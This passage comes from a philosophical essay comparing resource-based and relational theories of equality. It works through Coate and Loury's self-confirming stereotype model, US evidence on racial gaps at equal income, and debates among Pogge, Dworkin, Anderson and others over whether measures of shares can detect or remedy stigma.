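Equality keeps a smaller role in this ideal. Unger counts equal respect and equal opportunity as parts of freedom, and would tolerate no inequality of circumstance that threatens either. Where one does, he wants people to rely primarily on changing institutions and criticising beliefs, and only secondarily on compensatory redistribution. He would let different systems of property and contract exist side by side so that societies can experiment with them, and he hopes that self-employment and cooperatives will gradually replace wage labour. He thinks every able-bodied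 adult should at some time help to care for people outside the family, because money transfers bind citizens only weakly. He also wants the state to have the power to rescue groups from exclusion that they cannot overcome by acting together.

Unger comes close to Anderson in demanding equal respect, but he gives no account in the essay of functioning as an equal. He also warns that readers who expect "a metric of distributive justice" will be disappointed, so he supports neither side in the dispute over metrics.

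The charge against philosophers is too sweeping in Rawls's case. He counted the system of property in the means of production among the institutions that principles of justice govern, so his followers could demand changes to ownership as well as higher taxes. The charge better fits a government that shares Rawls's aims but pursues them only through the benefits system. Unger also holds that harmful inequalities get their force from institutions that resist change, but he does not trace, step by step, how a particular inequality would survive a transfer.

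### Stereotypes that confirm themselves

*Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) traces such a process in a mathematical model of hiring. In the model, employers assign workers to an ordinary job or a better one. Workers can do the better job only if they have trained for it, which may mean studying hard at school. Employers can't see who has trained, but they can see each worker's group and the result of an imperfect test.

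In this example, the groups are Greens and Blues, who start with the same resources and abilities. The cost of training, in effort and money, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 within each group, so 30 per cent of people in each face a cost below 0.3. The better job is worth 0.5 to anyone who gets it. The test is inconclusive for 60 per cent of trained workers and 20 per cent of untrained ones, and otherwise shows correctly whether a worker is trained. An employer gains as much from a trained hire as it loses from an untrained one.

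Employers hire everyone who passes and nobody who fails, so they only have to decide what to do about inconclusive results. If they accept them, a trained worker is certain to be hired, while an untrained one has a 20 per cent chance. Training raises a worker's chance by 80 percentage points and is worth 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so everyone whose training cost is below 0.4 trains. If employers reject inconclusive results, a trained worker has a 40 per cent chance and an untrained one has none. Training is then worth 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and only 20 per cent train.

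| | Employers accept inconclusive results | Employers reject inconclusive results |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the job for a trained worker | 100% | 40% |
| Chance of the job for an untrained worker | 20% | 0% |
| Workers who train | 40% | 20% |
| Trained workers among those with inconclusive results | 67% | 43% |
| Workers who get the job | 52% | 8% |

Whether an employer accepts or rejects workers with inconclusive results, that policy is the more profitable one once workers have responded to it. In a group of 100 workers where 40 train, 24 trained and 12 untrained people get inconclusive results. Two in three are trained, so accepting them is profitable. Where only 20 train, 12 trained and 16 untrained people get inconclusive results, and rejecting them is more profitable. The better policy changes at a training rate of 25 per cent, which lies between the two groups' rates, so an employer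 who slightly misjudged either group would still choose the same policy.

Employers can therefore accept inconclusive results from Greens and reject them from Blues, and experience will confirm their correct belief that Blues are less likely to have trained. Fricker's account of testimonial injustice does not clearly apply, since the employers need not be prejudiced and are reasoning well from accurate figures. Even so, 12 of every 20 trained Blues are rejected with a test result that would have got a Green the job. Coate and Loury add that it would be a mistake to attribute the difference to some inborn limitation of the Blues, because the groups began identical and employers' expectations created the gap.

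The stereotype benefits nobody in the model. If a trained hire is worth 1 to an employer and an untrained one costs 1, employers gain 40 − 12 = 28 from every 100 Greens and only 8 from every 100 Blues. No employer can fix this alone. Blues decide whether to train before they know which employer they will meet, so one firm's change of policy barely affects their prospects. The process works even if Blues feel none of the anxiety that psychologists describe in stereotype threat, as long as they judge their chances correctly.

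### Payments that leave the stereotype in place

Suppose the government equalises incomes. The job brings in an average of 0.52 × 0.5 = 0.26 per Green and 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.04 per Blue. Taxing each Green 0.11 and paying each Blue 0.11 gives both groups an average of 0.15.

Without the payment, a Blue whose training would cost 0.3 gets nothing if she does not train and can expect 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1 if she does. The payment adds 0.11 to both outcomes, making them 0.11 and 0.01. Training still leaves her 0.1 worse off, so she does not train. Because a lump sum is the same whether or not someone trains, the payment does not change this comparison for any Blue, and the tax does not change it for any Green. Next year 40 per cent of Greens and 20 per cent of Blues train, employers keep their policies, and the government has to make the transfer again.

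Coate and Loury did not consider lump sums, but the result follows from their assumptions. Some of these assumptions could fail in practice. If Blues could not afford a course and no bank would lend them the fee, a payment would let more of them train and might push the rate above 25 per cent. But their costs would then already have been higher than the Greens', which the example rules out.

The transfer benefits its recipients and could satisfy a theorist who cares only about income, but 52 per cent of Greens still hold the better job, compared with 8 per cent of Blues. A resource metric that included jobs or the powers of office would register this difference, so the model only weakly supports the claim that resource metrics fail to *detect* injustice. It more strongly supports the claim that changing shares of income does not *remedy* it.

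A different kind of payment can work, though. Coate and Loury show that a bonus paid to disadvantaged workers when they get the better job can break the stereotype. In the example, a bonus of 0.15 makes the job worth 0.65 to a Blue. Training is then worth 0.4 × 0.65 = 0.26, so 26 per cent of Blues train and employers begin to accept Blues with inconclusive results. That raises the training rate to 52 per cent. When the government phases out the bonus, the rate falls to 40 per cent, level with the Greens, and stays there. A bonus below 0.125 would not take the rate past 25 per cent, and the old pattern would return once the bonus stopped. Resourcists can fairly say that money solved the problem, though it did so by changing what Blues could expect from training.

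Hiring quotas are less predictable. Suppose Blues are a tenth of the workforce and the law requires employers to hire both groups at the same rate. Employers will find it cheaper to hire more Blues than to turn away Greens, and to reach a hiring rate of 52 per cent they will have to take some Blues who fail the test. In this example the quota works, because the share of Blues who train rises to 30 per cent, then 34, and approaches 40, after which the quota is no longer needed.

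Now suppose the job is worth 0.8 and an untrained hire costs an employer twice what a trained one brings in. Without a quota, 64 per cent of Greens and 32 per cent of Blues train. With one, the Blues' rate rises only to 36 per cent, because so many Blues who fail the test get the job anyway that most see little point in training. Employers need a rate of 40 per cent before they will accept inconclusive results voluntarily, so they go back to rejecting Blues with such results as soon as the quota ends. Coate and Loury call this a patronising equilibrium. In *Experimenting with Affirmative Action*, Kidd, Carlin and Pot (2008) tested the model with people in a laboratory. They reproduced the outcome in which a quota removes the stereotype, but not the patronising equilibrium.

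### Gaps at equal income

The model shows that a gap between groups can persist when incomes are equal. The best evidence on whether real gaps persist in this way comes from the United States, where researchers can link tax records across generations. *Race and Economic Opportunity in the United States* (Chetty, Hendren and colleagues, 2020) compares Black and white children whose parents had similar incomes, using data on 20 million children and their parents.

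In a study summarised by Chetty and Hendren, Black boys grew up to earn substantially less than white boys from families with the same income. This was true in 99 per cent of neighbourhoods. The gap remained among men from two-parent families with similar income, wealth and education, and even among boys from the same city block.

A prosperous childhood gave Black children little protection against falling to the bottom. Those whose parents were in the top fifth of incomes were almost as likely to end up in the bottom fifth as to stay in the top one, while white children from the same income group were nearly five times as likely to stay in the top fifth as to fall to the bottom. Among children from the poorest fifth of families, 10.6 per cent of white children reached the richest fifth, compared with 2.5 per cent of Black children.

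The researchers found no such gap among women. Black women earned slightly more than white women whose parents had the same income, and the two groups had similar wages and hours of work. This counts against any explanation that should apply to both sexes, including inborn differences in ability, since Black girls score lower than white girls on school tests but earn as much later. The pattern is also only weak evidence for self-confirming stereotypes. Coate and Loury's model can explain it if employers think badly of Black men and not of Black women. But the model can explain almost any pattern if employers' beliefs are chosen to fit.

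Race still affects Black women who earn as much as white women. In *Maternal and Infant Health Inequality* (2022), Kennedy-Moulton, Miller and colleagues linked records of all births in California from 2007 to 2016 to the parents' tax returns. Black mothers and infants had much worse health than white ones at every level of income, and the gap did not close as income rose.

| Outcome | Black families, top of the income range | White families, bottom of the income range |
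|---|---|---|
| Low birth weight (under 2,500 grams) | 14.0% | 7.4% |
| Birth before 37 weeks | 15.0% | 9.1% |
| Infant deaths per 1,000 births | 6.4 | 5.8 |
| Maternal deaths per 10,000 births | 4.3 | 2.7 |

The rows for birth weight and early birth compare the richest and poorest twentieths of parents, and the differences are too large to be chance. Deaths are much rarer, so Kennedy-Moulton and colleagues had to use wider bands, tenths for infants and fifths for mothers. The differences in infant and maternal deaths could easily be chance.

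The comparison across incomes exaggerates the racial gap. Among all California parents, 10.2 per cent of babies born to the richest twentieth were underweight, against 8.2 per cent of those born to the poorest twentieth. The researchers attribute this largely to the mothers' age and to multiple births, which are more common among rich parents partly because they use more fertility treatment. Some of the difference between rich Black families and poor white ones will have the same causes. Comparing Black and white families at the same income avoids most of this problem, and the gap is still wide.

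Income did matter for survival. Infants of the richest parents died at a rate of 3.4 per 1,000, compared with 7.1 for infants of the poorest, even though the rich had riskier pregnancies. The researchers' comparison with Sweden, which has universal health insurance and a broad safety net, suggests that institutions also matter. The poorest Swedish infants had better birth weights and died less often than Californian infants at any income level. A resourcist could reasonably treat Swedish health care as a resource that Californians lack.

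Coate and Loury's mechanism works through people's decisions about training, so it cannot directly explain why a baby is born underweight. At most, it might act through the mother's earlier experience of looking for work. If social structures cause the gap in infant health, they are probably different ones.

### What equal incomes leave open

Kennedy-Moulton and colleagues conclude that policies targeting only economic disadvantage cannot achieve racial equality in health. Their figures show that equal parental income is not enough, but the study matched families on income alone, so it does not establish whether equal resources would be enough.

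Suppose a Black couple and a white couple each earn $60,000 a year, but the white couple own a house worth $250,000 while the Black couple rent. Only the white couple can borrow against a home if one of them falls ill, or choose where to live without much regard to the rent. Their incomes are equal, but their resources are very unequal. The couples may also have had different incomes for most of their lives, and conditions long before a pregnancy can affect it. Anyone who wants to explain the gap that remains at equal incomes by stigma or self-confirming beliefs must first rule out these differences.

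Families with equal incomes can also raise their children in quite different neighbourhoods. Chetty and Hendren report that 63 per cent of white children grow up in areas where fewer than a tenth of people are poor and more than half of white fathers are present. Fewer than 5 per cent of Black children grow up in areas with similarly low poverty where more than half of Black fathers are present.

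The study of earnings deals with much of this because Chetty and colleagues also matched families on wealth, education and city block. Their result is therefore much harder to explain by unequal holdings than the one on infant health. Some doubt remains about wealth, because the gap in school test scores that Brighouse discussed shrank when researchers accounted for grandparents' income and wealth, and a family's own assets may be a poor guide to what relatives could provide in an emergency.

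If unequal resources do not explain the gap, one possible cause is that employers refuse to promote Black men they know to be capable, rather than acting on the accurate but self-fulfilling beliefs in the model. Incarceration may account for part of it, since 21 per cent of Black men from the poorest families were incarcerated on a given day. Within areas of low poverty, the gap was smallest where white residents showed less racial bias, measured with tests of implicit attitudes and Google searches, and where more Black fathers lived with their families. The presence of fathers in the neighbourhood predicted a boy's prospects whether or not his own father lived at home.

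The finding about bias is consistent with white people's attitudes holding Black men back, but places with less bias may differ in other ways, and residents' attitudes are not the same as employers' beliefs. Black boys who moved to better areas earned more as adults the earlier they moved, which is better evidence that surroundings cause part of the gap. But a move changes a boy's school, friends, neighbours and local police at once, so researchers can't tell from this which of them made the difference. To test Coate and Loury's mechanism, researchers would need to find employers who changed how they treated applicants from one group whose qualifications were unclear, then see whether more of that group trained.

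Matching can also hide the mechanism it is meant to isolate. If stereotypes keep a group out of good jobs, its members will have lower incomes, less wealth and poorer neighbourhoods as a result. A researcher who compares only people with similar incomes, wealth and neighbourhoods therefore removes part of the effect. In the example, Greens and Blues who hold the better job receive the same pay. A study of those workers alone would find no pay gap, although 52 per cent of Greens and only 8 per cent of Blues held that job.

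## Whether a longer list of resources solves the problem

Critics of resource metrics say that Maya and Tom are not equals even though they hold equal shares. A resourcist can answer that the critics' list of resources is too short. Pogge complains that Sen and Nussbaum sometimes compare a crude resource metric, such as average income, with a refined capability metric, and then conclude that capability metrics are better in general. He accuses Rawls of making the same mistake in favor of resources. A fair test of resource metrics has to use the best list of resources anyone can draw up.

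Pogge's own list is long. It includes public goods as well as private ones, so rising crime or a polluted river reduces what people hold. He also deducts whatever people normally have to spend to enjoy a good. Someone who sells fast food in Alaska for $910 a month is worse off than someone who does the same work in San Diego for $900, because warm clothes and heating cost more than the extra $10. Pogge admits that actual resourcists, including Rawls, had neglected such differences, but he thinks the correction is in the spirit of their approach.

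Deductions of this kind capture part of what happens to Maya. Rawls proposed adding leisure to the list of primary goods after the economist Richard Musgrave raised the problem, and Pogge suggests dividing income by hours worked as a simple way to combine income and leisure. Suppose Maya and Tom both earn £42,000 a year, but Tom works 1,800 hours and Maya works 2,000 because she spends 200 unpaid hours preparing extra evidence so that clients will accept her reports. Tom then earns £23.33 an hour and Maya earns £21. If she stops preparing the evidence and lets clients check everything with Tom, she works 1,800 hours too, and the gap closes. By this measure her position has improved, although her clients trust her no more than before.

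### The social bases of self-respect

The social bases of self-respect, an item on Rawls's original list, seem to fit Maya's case. He meant the features of a society's institutions that citizens normally need to have a lively sense of their own worth and to pursue their aims with confidence. He once called self-respect perhaps the most important primary good. A resourcist can say that Maya has less of its social bases than Tom, and that Rawls's metric therefore already captured the injustice she suffers.

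Whether this works depends on what counts as a social basis. Rawls thought mainly of equal citizenship. He held that in a just society, people's self-respect would rest on equal rights that everyone publicly affirms, not on their incomes. Maya already has those rights. Pogge would add relative income, perhaps as the ratio of a person's income to the median, because people who are poor by local standards may be unable to take part in the life around them. If the median is £35,000, Maya and Tom each score 1.2. Officials could check both rights and relative income fairly easily, but the two surveyors come out the same on each.

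To tell them apart, the resourcist has to count how other people respond to Maya. A researcher could measure this by following each surveyor on 50 site visits and recording how often the client asks a colleague to confirm the answer, which might happen on 30 of Maya's visits and 4 of Tom's. Weighting the result is harder, because someone has to decide how much income would make up for a doubted answer before the index can rank anyone. Pogge raises this problem against capability theorists, arguing that it would be extremely difficult to agree on a list of capabilities, how to measure them and their relative importance. A resourcist who adds clients' responses to the list faces much the same problem.

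It is also unclear whether the new index still measures resources. Begon (2013), in *Policy without Paternalism*, a doctoral thesis that defends a version of the capability approach, points out that Pogge's resources include the social bases of self-respect and being able to plan one's own life. Such items, she says, "seem more like activities – or functionings". If planning one's life can be a resource, and resourcists may count access as well as possession, it is hard to say why being well nourished could not be one too.

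Begon concludes that Pogge's theory collapses into a capability view. She notes that both sides agree that governments can redistribute only resources and that resources are valuable only for what people can do with them. They differ over whether a person's share should depend on how well she in particular can convert resources into functionings. Pogge says shares should instead match the standard needs of human beings. But he counts a need as standard if anyone would have it in the same circumstances, such as the need for warmer clothes in a cold place or for dentures in old age. Begon argues that someone who has adjusted shares for climate, disease and age has no good reason to refuse to adjust them for needs that only some people have.

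Pogge would ignore only differences to which society has made no substantial contribution, such as ordinary genetic variation, damage people do to themselves and plain bad luck. He says that social characteristics affecting people's opportunities "can and should be included in a resource metric". On this view, a resourcist may count the clients' doubts without borrowing from Sen, because the doubts are a social fact. The two approaches would still disagree about a surveyor who speaks slowly because of an inborn stammer, if everyone listens to him properly. The resource approach therefore does not fully collapse into Sen's, and Begon's argument matters less for stigma than for natural differences.

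Begon also objects to the stopping point itself. Pogge accepts that a woman disabled by a childhood traffic accident has a stronger claim to compensation than a woman with an equivalent disability that society did nothing to cause. Begon thinks this sorts people into the deserving and the undeserving needy, which she calls unjustified and insulting. Her objection is strong in the case of the two women, but it doesn't weaken Maya's claim, since society caused all of her difficulty.

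A list that can take in any social fact has a different weakness, because the resourcist can extend it every time a critic produces a new case. The two imaginary copies of Maya's firm had the same shares, x, so the metric M(x) gave them the same score. If the resourcist instead measures M(x, s), where s records how people respond to one another, the firms get different scores because they differ in s, and the same-shares argument no longer applies. Pogge saw this danger in another setting. He observes that if a racist may write skin colour into the definition of a person's share, then a rule that we judge a society only by its pattern of shares rules out nothing.

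The list would then record injustices that someone had already found by other means. Pogge describes roughly this procedure and sees no harm in it. He calls Nussbaum's list of capabilities a useful guide for drawing up a list of resources, and he thinks facts about functioning can show where a list has gone wrong. If many people above the international poverty line are malnourished, for instance, the line may be too low, or families may be giving girls and women less than their share of the food.

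His traffic signal example has the same feature. He says that a society whose signals are visible but inaudible does not treat blind people equally, and might make up for this by giving them guide dogs. To recognize this inequality, one has to know that blind people cannot use the signals to cross the road safely, which is information about a capability. Examining the signals is not enough, because they stand at the same crossings for everyone. Pogge's final metric may list only resources, but its compilers need to know what people can do.

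### What people would hold without prejudice

Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher, gave resource theorists a more systematic way of dealing with prejudice. He used "resources" more widely than Pogge does, to include a person's health and physical abilities, so Kelleher does not count him as a resourcist. But his approach to prejudice does not depend on that wider usage, and a resourcist could adopt it.

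Dworkin imagined shipwrecked people who divide up an island by auction, each bidding with the same number of clamshells. The division is equal if nobody would rather have another person's bundle. But if most of the islanders despise a minority, they can bid together for land on condition that none of the minority live there, and the minority will end up with fewer or worse plots. Dworkin's *principle of independence* is meant to protect people from having less because others hold them in contempt. In effect, applying it means comparing what they have with what they would have had if prejudice had not shaped the market.

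In *Capabilities, resources, and systematic injustice*, a study of gender inequality, Browne and Stears (2005) reject the common assumption that Sen's approach deals better than Dworkin's with observable inequalities. They argue that Dworkin's theory can identify and respond to structural inequalities that the capability approach does not reach.

Suppose Maya and Tom leave the firm and work for themselves. Each does 100 equally good surveys a year. Tom can charge £400 for each survey, but Maya can charge only £340 because clients trust her less, so he earns £40,000 and she earns £34,000. An ordinary resource metric records the £6,000 gap but not its cause. Under the principle of independence, we ask what unprejudiced clients would have paid her, and the whole £6,000 counts as unjust. If her surveys were better than Tom's and unprejudiced clients would have paid £450 for each, she should have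 earned £45,000, and a rule of equal incomes would understate her loss.

A capability theorist who asks only whether Maya has enough might see nothing wrong here, because with £34,000 a year she can feed and house herself, travel, vote and appear in public without shame. Sen has also conceded, in a passage Pogge quotes, that capabilities do not distinguish a shortfall caused by someone violating a person's freedom from the same shortfall caused by an internal debility. He thought an adequate theory of justice could not ignore the difference. Dworkin's principle makes the cause of the shortfall the main question.

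Not everyone would agree with Browne and Stears that Dworkin's theory copes better. Pierik and Robeyns (2007), in *Resources versus Capabilities*, argue that Dworkin was wrong to say that Sen's approach offers no genuine alternative to his own. One difference they identify is how well each theory can judge social structures tied to people's social endowments, which is close to the issue on which Browne and Stears prefer Dworkin.

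It is difficult in practice to estimate what resources people would have had without prejudice. A researcher could estimate what clients would pay for Maya's reports by removing her name from some of them. It would be much harder to estimate how many more women would have trained as surveyors, or what they would have charged, if nobody had ever doubted that women could do the job. There is less evidence the further back the calculation goes.

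The principle also helps least in the version of the case where Maya never left the firm. Her employer pays her and Tom the same £42,000. If both would have earned that without any prejudice, her actual holdings match the ideal ones, and the principle gives her no ground for complaint, even though clients still check her answers with Tom. A resourcist could extend the comparison from income to the trust Maya would have had from unprejudiced clients, but that again adds to the list of resources.

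Even where the principle works, it raises a problem for a theory based on shares. Imagine two islanders who end up with equally small plots. One was outbid by people who wanted more room for vegetables, and the other by people who did not want him as a neighbour. On Dworkin's view, only the second has suffered from contempt. The principle helps us detect injustice by directing attention to the attitudes that produced the shares, which is where relational egalitarians would say the injustice was in the first place.

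### Real disadvantage outside justice

Other replies accept that the disadvantage exists but dispute what to call it. Kelly (2010), in *Equal opportunity, unequal capability*, argues that the debate is overblown if capability theorists want only some sensitivity to individual needs, because Rawls already allowed adjustments for medical problems and learning disabilities, for example. Both approaches can also limit what people owe to those with special needs. If capability theorists instead demand that institutions give each citizen certain capabilities equally and maintain them through life, Kelly thinks the resulting differences between the two approaches do not favour theirs.

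This reply needs a way of telling injustices from other disadvantages. Kelleher reconstructs one, which he calls the contributor-based model, and adapts a story of Sen's to explain it. Three children, Anne, Bob and Carla, want the same flute. Anne is the only one who can play it, and Bob is so poor that he has no other toys. In Kelleher's version, all three made the flute together. The obvious answer is that they should share it equally, whatever use each can make of it, because their work gives each of them an equal claim. Resourcists can likewise say that members of a society have claims to fair shares of what they produce together, which is resources.

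Pogge applies similar reasoning to kidneys. If some people have two working kidneys and others have none, it would be better, in the abstract, for everyone to have one. Most people still deny that a government may simply redistribute the kidneys, because their owners have a claim to them. Pogge thinks that people who help produce a society's wealth likewise acquire claims that limit what the government may do to even out capabilities. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon has suggested that a similar idea may explain why Rawls opposed the capability approach.

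The model answers Sen's wheelchair example well, but it fits Maya's case poorly. Suppose the children share the flute equally, but the neighbours praise Bob and Carla for making it and treat Anne as if she had only watched. Anne has her third of the flute but lacks credit for the work, which is also a product of joint work. Maya, likewise, has contributed as much as Tom to the firm's good name, yet most of the clients' trust goes to him. If a resourcist counts that trust as part of the joint product, Maya's share is too small. Otherwise, the resourcist has to explain why contributors have a claim to the money but not to recognition.

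Tom cannot use one of Pogge's better arguments either. A person who gets less out of a given income may complain that this is no fault of hers. Someone who gets more out of it can answer that it is no fault of his either, and that he should not have to pay for the difference. Pogge concludes that the complaints cancel out, since each assumes the metric it is supposed to support. But if clients stopped discounting Maya's word, Tom would lose only the extra trust that their prejudice had brought him, not a natural gift.

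Pogge never offered this defence for cases like Maya's. He distinguishes complaints about discrimination within an institution, about an institution's failure to counter discrimination in the surrounding culture, and about its failure to compensate people for natural disadvantages. He thinks both kinds of discrimination pose equally serious problems for resourcists and capability theorists, so he sets discrimination aside and argues only about compensation. Maya's complaint concerns discrimination in the culture around her firm. Pogge says institutions facing such a complaint have to reduce the worst effects, help to dissolve the prejudice and avoid putting new burdens on innocent people. Helping to dissolve a prejudice is not a way of distributing anything, though a distribution might sometimes contribute to it.

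Pogge also supplies an argument against Rawls. Rawls asks which principles people would choose from behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing who they will be. He assumes that they want to succeed in whatever aims they have. Pogge observes that health, energy and intelligence affect success as well as money does, so people behind the veil would want extra resources to go to those with the least natural advantages. They would choose something like a capability metric. Pogge remains a resourcist because he rejects the thought experiment, which a follower of Rawls cannot do. By the same reasoning, people behind the veil would presumably want protection from the stigma they might suffer.

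Kelleher accepts that the contributor-based model expresses important ideals of fairness and reciprocity, but denies that it can exclude all other ideals from justice. He gives more weight to Pogge's worry that capability theorists make unlimited demands and rarely say who will pay. In response he proposes *supply-side sufficiency*, which would require people to show enough concern for one another's shortfalls, given the other claims on their time and money. Most theories of sufficiency instead require society to raise everyone to some level of capability.

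Kelleher uses the ability to think and judge for oneself as an example. Citizens of a democracy control one another's lives through the laws they vote for, so they have a duty to care whether their fellow citizens can take a meaningful part in governing. That duty doesn't require them to remove every shortfall, which may be impossible. To the objection that "enough concern" is vague, he replies that no sharp line separates the risks of sober and drunk driving either, yet nobody concludes that laws against drunk driving are not a matter of justice.

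Kelleher's rule suits Maya's managers better than it suits the clients. The managers might show sufficient concern by taking reasonable steps on her behalf, even if a few clients went on consulting Tom. But the clients are causing the shortfall, and showing moderate concern while they continue to do so would not be much of a defence.

### Sharing out relationships and status

A bolder way to lengthen the list is to treat relationships as goods to distribute. Cordelli, in *Justice as Fairness and Relational Resources*, observes that people draw on their relationships for many purposes. A friend may give advice and encouragement before a job interview, or be trusting enough to join a risky business venture. Members of an association may gain confidence when others recognise their projects. Sociologists call such goods relational capital because people can use them productively, as they use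 money, though Cordelli adds that they cannot be reduced to economic capital.

Adding contacts to the list reveals some hidden inequalities. Two new graduates may have identical degrees and savings, while only one knows three experienced surveyors who will read his applications. But not everything of value in a relationship is a resource in Cordelli's sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Relationship Goods* uses a broader category that includes companionship, sympathy, loyalty and trust, and extends to relationships that are personal without being close. It separates these goods from others, such as social inclusion, that people can enjoy without any personal encounter. Maya's difficulty is mostly with clients she barely knows, so a list of useful friendships would leave most of it out.

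The philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen goes further and argues that egalitarians can treat social standing itself as something to distribute. A theory of shares could then require that people have equal standing, and distributive and relational egalitarians would have much less to disagree about.

All such proposals face Young's objection that power and respect are relations between people, not possessions. The objection is weaker than it may seem. Legal rights are relations too, since my right to a path consists in what others may and may not do about my using it. Young accepted this and thought it misleading to speak of distributing rights as well. But people can sensibly compare relations. We understand the claim that a manager has more power than a trainee, or that clients give Maya less respect than Tom. Pogge calls the powers of office and the social bases of self-respect "intrinsically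 relational", and he doesn't think this disqualifies them as resources.

A better reason for doubt is that people can have equal amounts of standing without treating one another as equals. Suppose Ada, Ben and Cleo work together in one of three offices. In the first, the ladder, Ada gives orders to the other two and talks down to them, and Ben does the same to Cleo. In the second, the circle, Ada treats Ben this way, Ben treats Cleo this way, and Cleo treats Ada this way. In the third, the office of equals, nobody treats anyone this way. As a crude measure of standing, the table gives each person's number of inferiors minus their number of superiors.

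| Office | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladder | +2 | 0 | −2 |
| Circle | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Office of equals | 0 | 0 | 0 |

By this measure, the circle is as good as the office of equals, even though everyone in it has a boss who treats them with contempt. The example is artificial, but it applies the same-shares argument to standing instead of money.

A distributive theorist can count something else, such as the number of colleagues with whom each person is on equal terms. Everyone then scores 0 in the circle and 2 in the office of equals, so the count distinguishes the two. Yet both offices satisfy a rule of equal shares, because everyone within each office scores the same. To prefer the office of equals, the theorist has to add that a greater number of equal relationships is better, or that everyone should have enough of them. More oddly, Ada and Cleo both score 0 in the ladder,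 although one of them is at the top and the other at the bottom, because when two people are on unequal terms, neither is on equal terms with the other.

A distributive theorist could remove these difficulties by recording each person's superiors, inferiors and equals separately, and there seems to be no reason not to. But the theorist would then be describing who ranks above whom and using a view about ranking to decide which rankings are bad, so the theory would measure standing correctly because it had adopted the relational ideal.

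Relational egalitarians can't claim to have fully worked out that ideal. Floris (2023) says in *Egalitarian Relations, Unequal Distributions, and Functioning Self-Respect* that until recently they mostly criticised distributive views and identified hierarchies they opposed, without giving a positive account of what a society of equals demands. He credits the philosopher Christian Schemmel with the first systematic account.

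Treating status as a resource also gives odd results for the people who have the most of it. Fourie (2022), in *How Being Better Off Is Bad for You*, argues that injustice harms the people who benefit from it, though far less than the people it oppresses. She describes damage to their knowledge, values, emotions, health, relationships and moral character. For example, privileged people may stay ignorant of how their society works, and ideals of masculinity may discourage men from caring for their children and push them towards dangerous work. Fourie thinks that relational egalitarians can identify these harms but distributive egalitarians cannot.

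That seems too strong. A metric with a long enough list could include men's shorter lives, or Tom's failure to learn from mistakes that no client ever questions. But an index that adds everything together would subtract these losses from Tom's advantage, so the gap between him and Maya would look smaller. Fourie argues that many of these harms help sustain the hierarchy. A man who believes he owes his position to merit has little reason to change anything. For a relational egalitarian, Tom's ignorance is part of what is wrong with the firm and does not offset Maya's loss.

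### The charge of marking people as inferior

Pogge also argues that capability theorists are in no position to complain about stigma, since their own metric produces it. He wants a society to regard the countless differences between people as horizontal, like the difference between green eyes and brown ones. Many of us would swap our memory or height for someone else's, but few would swap all our natural features. People also tend to prize what they have, so musical people attach great importance to music and clever people to intelligence. There is no agreed way to rank one person's complete endowment above another's.

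According to Pogge, a capability theorist needs such a ranking. Anyone who claims extra resources because of a disability must present herself as worse endowed than others overall. Many disability groups reject that description. Some Deaf couples, for example, have asked for help to conceive deaf children. Labelling disabled people as inferior may also affect decisions other than compensation, for instance by leading health services to give their years of life less weight when allocating scarce treatment.

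Rousseau had a similar worry. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he criticised people for taking social inequalities as a sign of natural ones, and then using the supposed natural inequality to justify the institutions responsible for the social ones. Anderson had mocked luck egalitarians by imagining the insulting letters their ideal state would send with its payments. Pogge writes a similar letter for her theory, addressed "Dear Naturally Disfavored", telling the recipient that her inferior endowments entitle her to special benefits. He notes that Anderson would provide wheelchairs, and that she was prepared to consider state-funded plastic surgery for people whose looks expose them to exclusion that a liberal society cannot wholly prevent.

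Anderson replies that nobody has a claim merely because she lacks some natural endowment. What a person can do depends on both her body and her surroundings, and she has a claim when the combination keeps her from standing as an equal. A man who cannot climb the steps of the town hall can object, without calling himself inferior, that the public has put up a building that admits some citizens and not others. Pogge has his resourcist make almost the same argument about blind people and traffic signals.

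The reply succeeds for steps and signals, where the problem can plausibly be blamed on the surroundings. Plastic surgery is a harder case because it changes the person but not the people who shunned them. Someone who receives it might reasonably feel that the state had sided with those people. But a resourcist state that offered a cash grant for the same purpose would send much the same message. The stigma comes more from the choice of remedy and the reason officials give for it than from the metric they use to identify who is excluded.

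Neither metric has to insult Maya. An official who applied the capability approach would report that clients do not believe her, which is no reflection on her abilities. Pogge says that women's suffering around the world comes overwhelmingly from institutions and customs that make too much of biological difference, and that women can demand equal treatment without claiming any special need. Anderson could agree with both claims. She and Pogge disagree chiefly about people with natural disadvantages, and their debate has less bearing on stigma than its length would suggest.

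### Detection, constitution and remedy

Three of the replies refute the general claim that a measure of shares cannot detect such injustices. A resourcist who counts the clients' responses among the social bases of self-respect will give the two copies of Maya's firm different scores. Dworkin's principle exposes prejudice wherever it has affected prices or incomes, and a full enough record of people's standing would expose it elsewhere. The claim still holds for lists that contain only income, rights and schooling, which are the lists governments mostly keep. The argument that such disadvantages lie outside justice does not refute it, since people who make that argument agree that their metric leaves the disadvantages out.

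None of the replies shows that the injustice consists in people's shares of resources. Every list of resources relies on some view about what matters, and income is included only because of what people can do with it, so it is not enough to object that the longer lists rely on a view about how people should treat one another. The office where each person shows contempt for the next, in a circle, is better evidence. Everyone there has the same share of standing, so a theorist who wants to object must appeal to how they treat one another.

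A longer list does not weaken the claim about remedies either, because recording a good is different from being able to supply it. An official may know exactly how much less trust Maya gets than Tom and still have no way to give her more. Money sometimes changes beliefs indirectly, as the bonus does in Coate and Loury's model of hiring. Whether something similar would work on Maya's clients depends on what changes their minds, and we cannot learn that by adding another item to the list of resources.

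## Remedies other than redistribution

An official cannot give Maya her clients' trust but could offer her money. Suppose the firm pays each of its women surveyors a supplement of £2,000 a year to make up for clients who doubt them. Maya is £2,000 a year better off, but the clients still look to Tom. Some may hear about the supplement and conclude that women surveyors cannot manage without help, which would make those clients' trust harder to win. In Coate and Loury's model, a lump sum left employers' beliefs unchanged, but in real life a payment can also make beliefs worse.

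### Help that marks its recipients

Fraser uses the term *affirmative redistribution* for measures that change who ends up with what but not the arrangements that produced the pattern. *Transformative redistribution* changes those arrangements, such as the way a society divides paid work and childcare. Because affirmative measures don't change the cause, a government has to keep repeating them. Each round singles out the same recipients, and other people come to see them as different and inferior.

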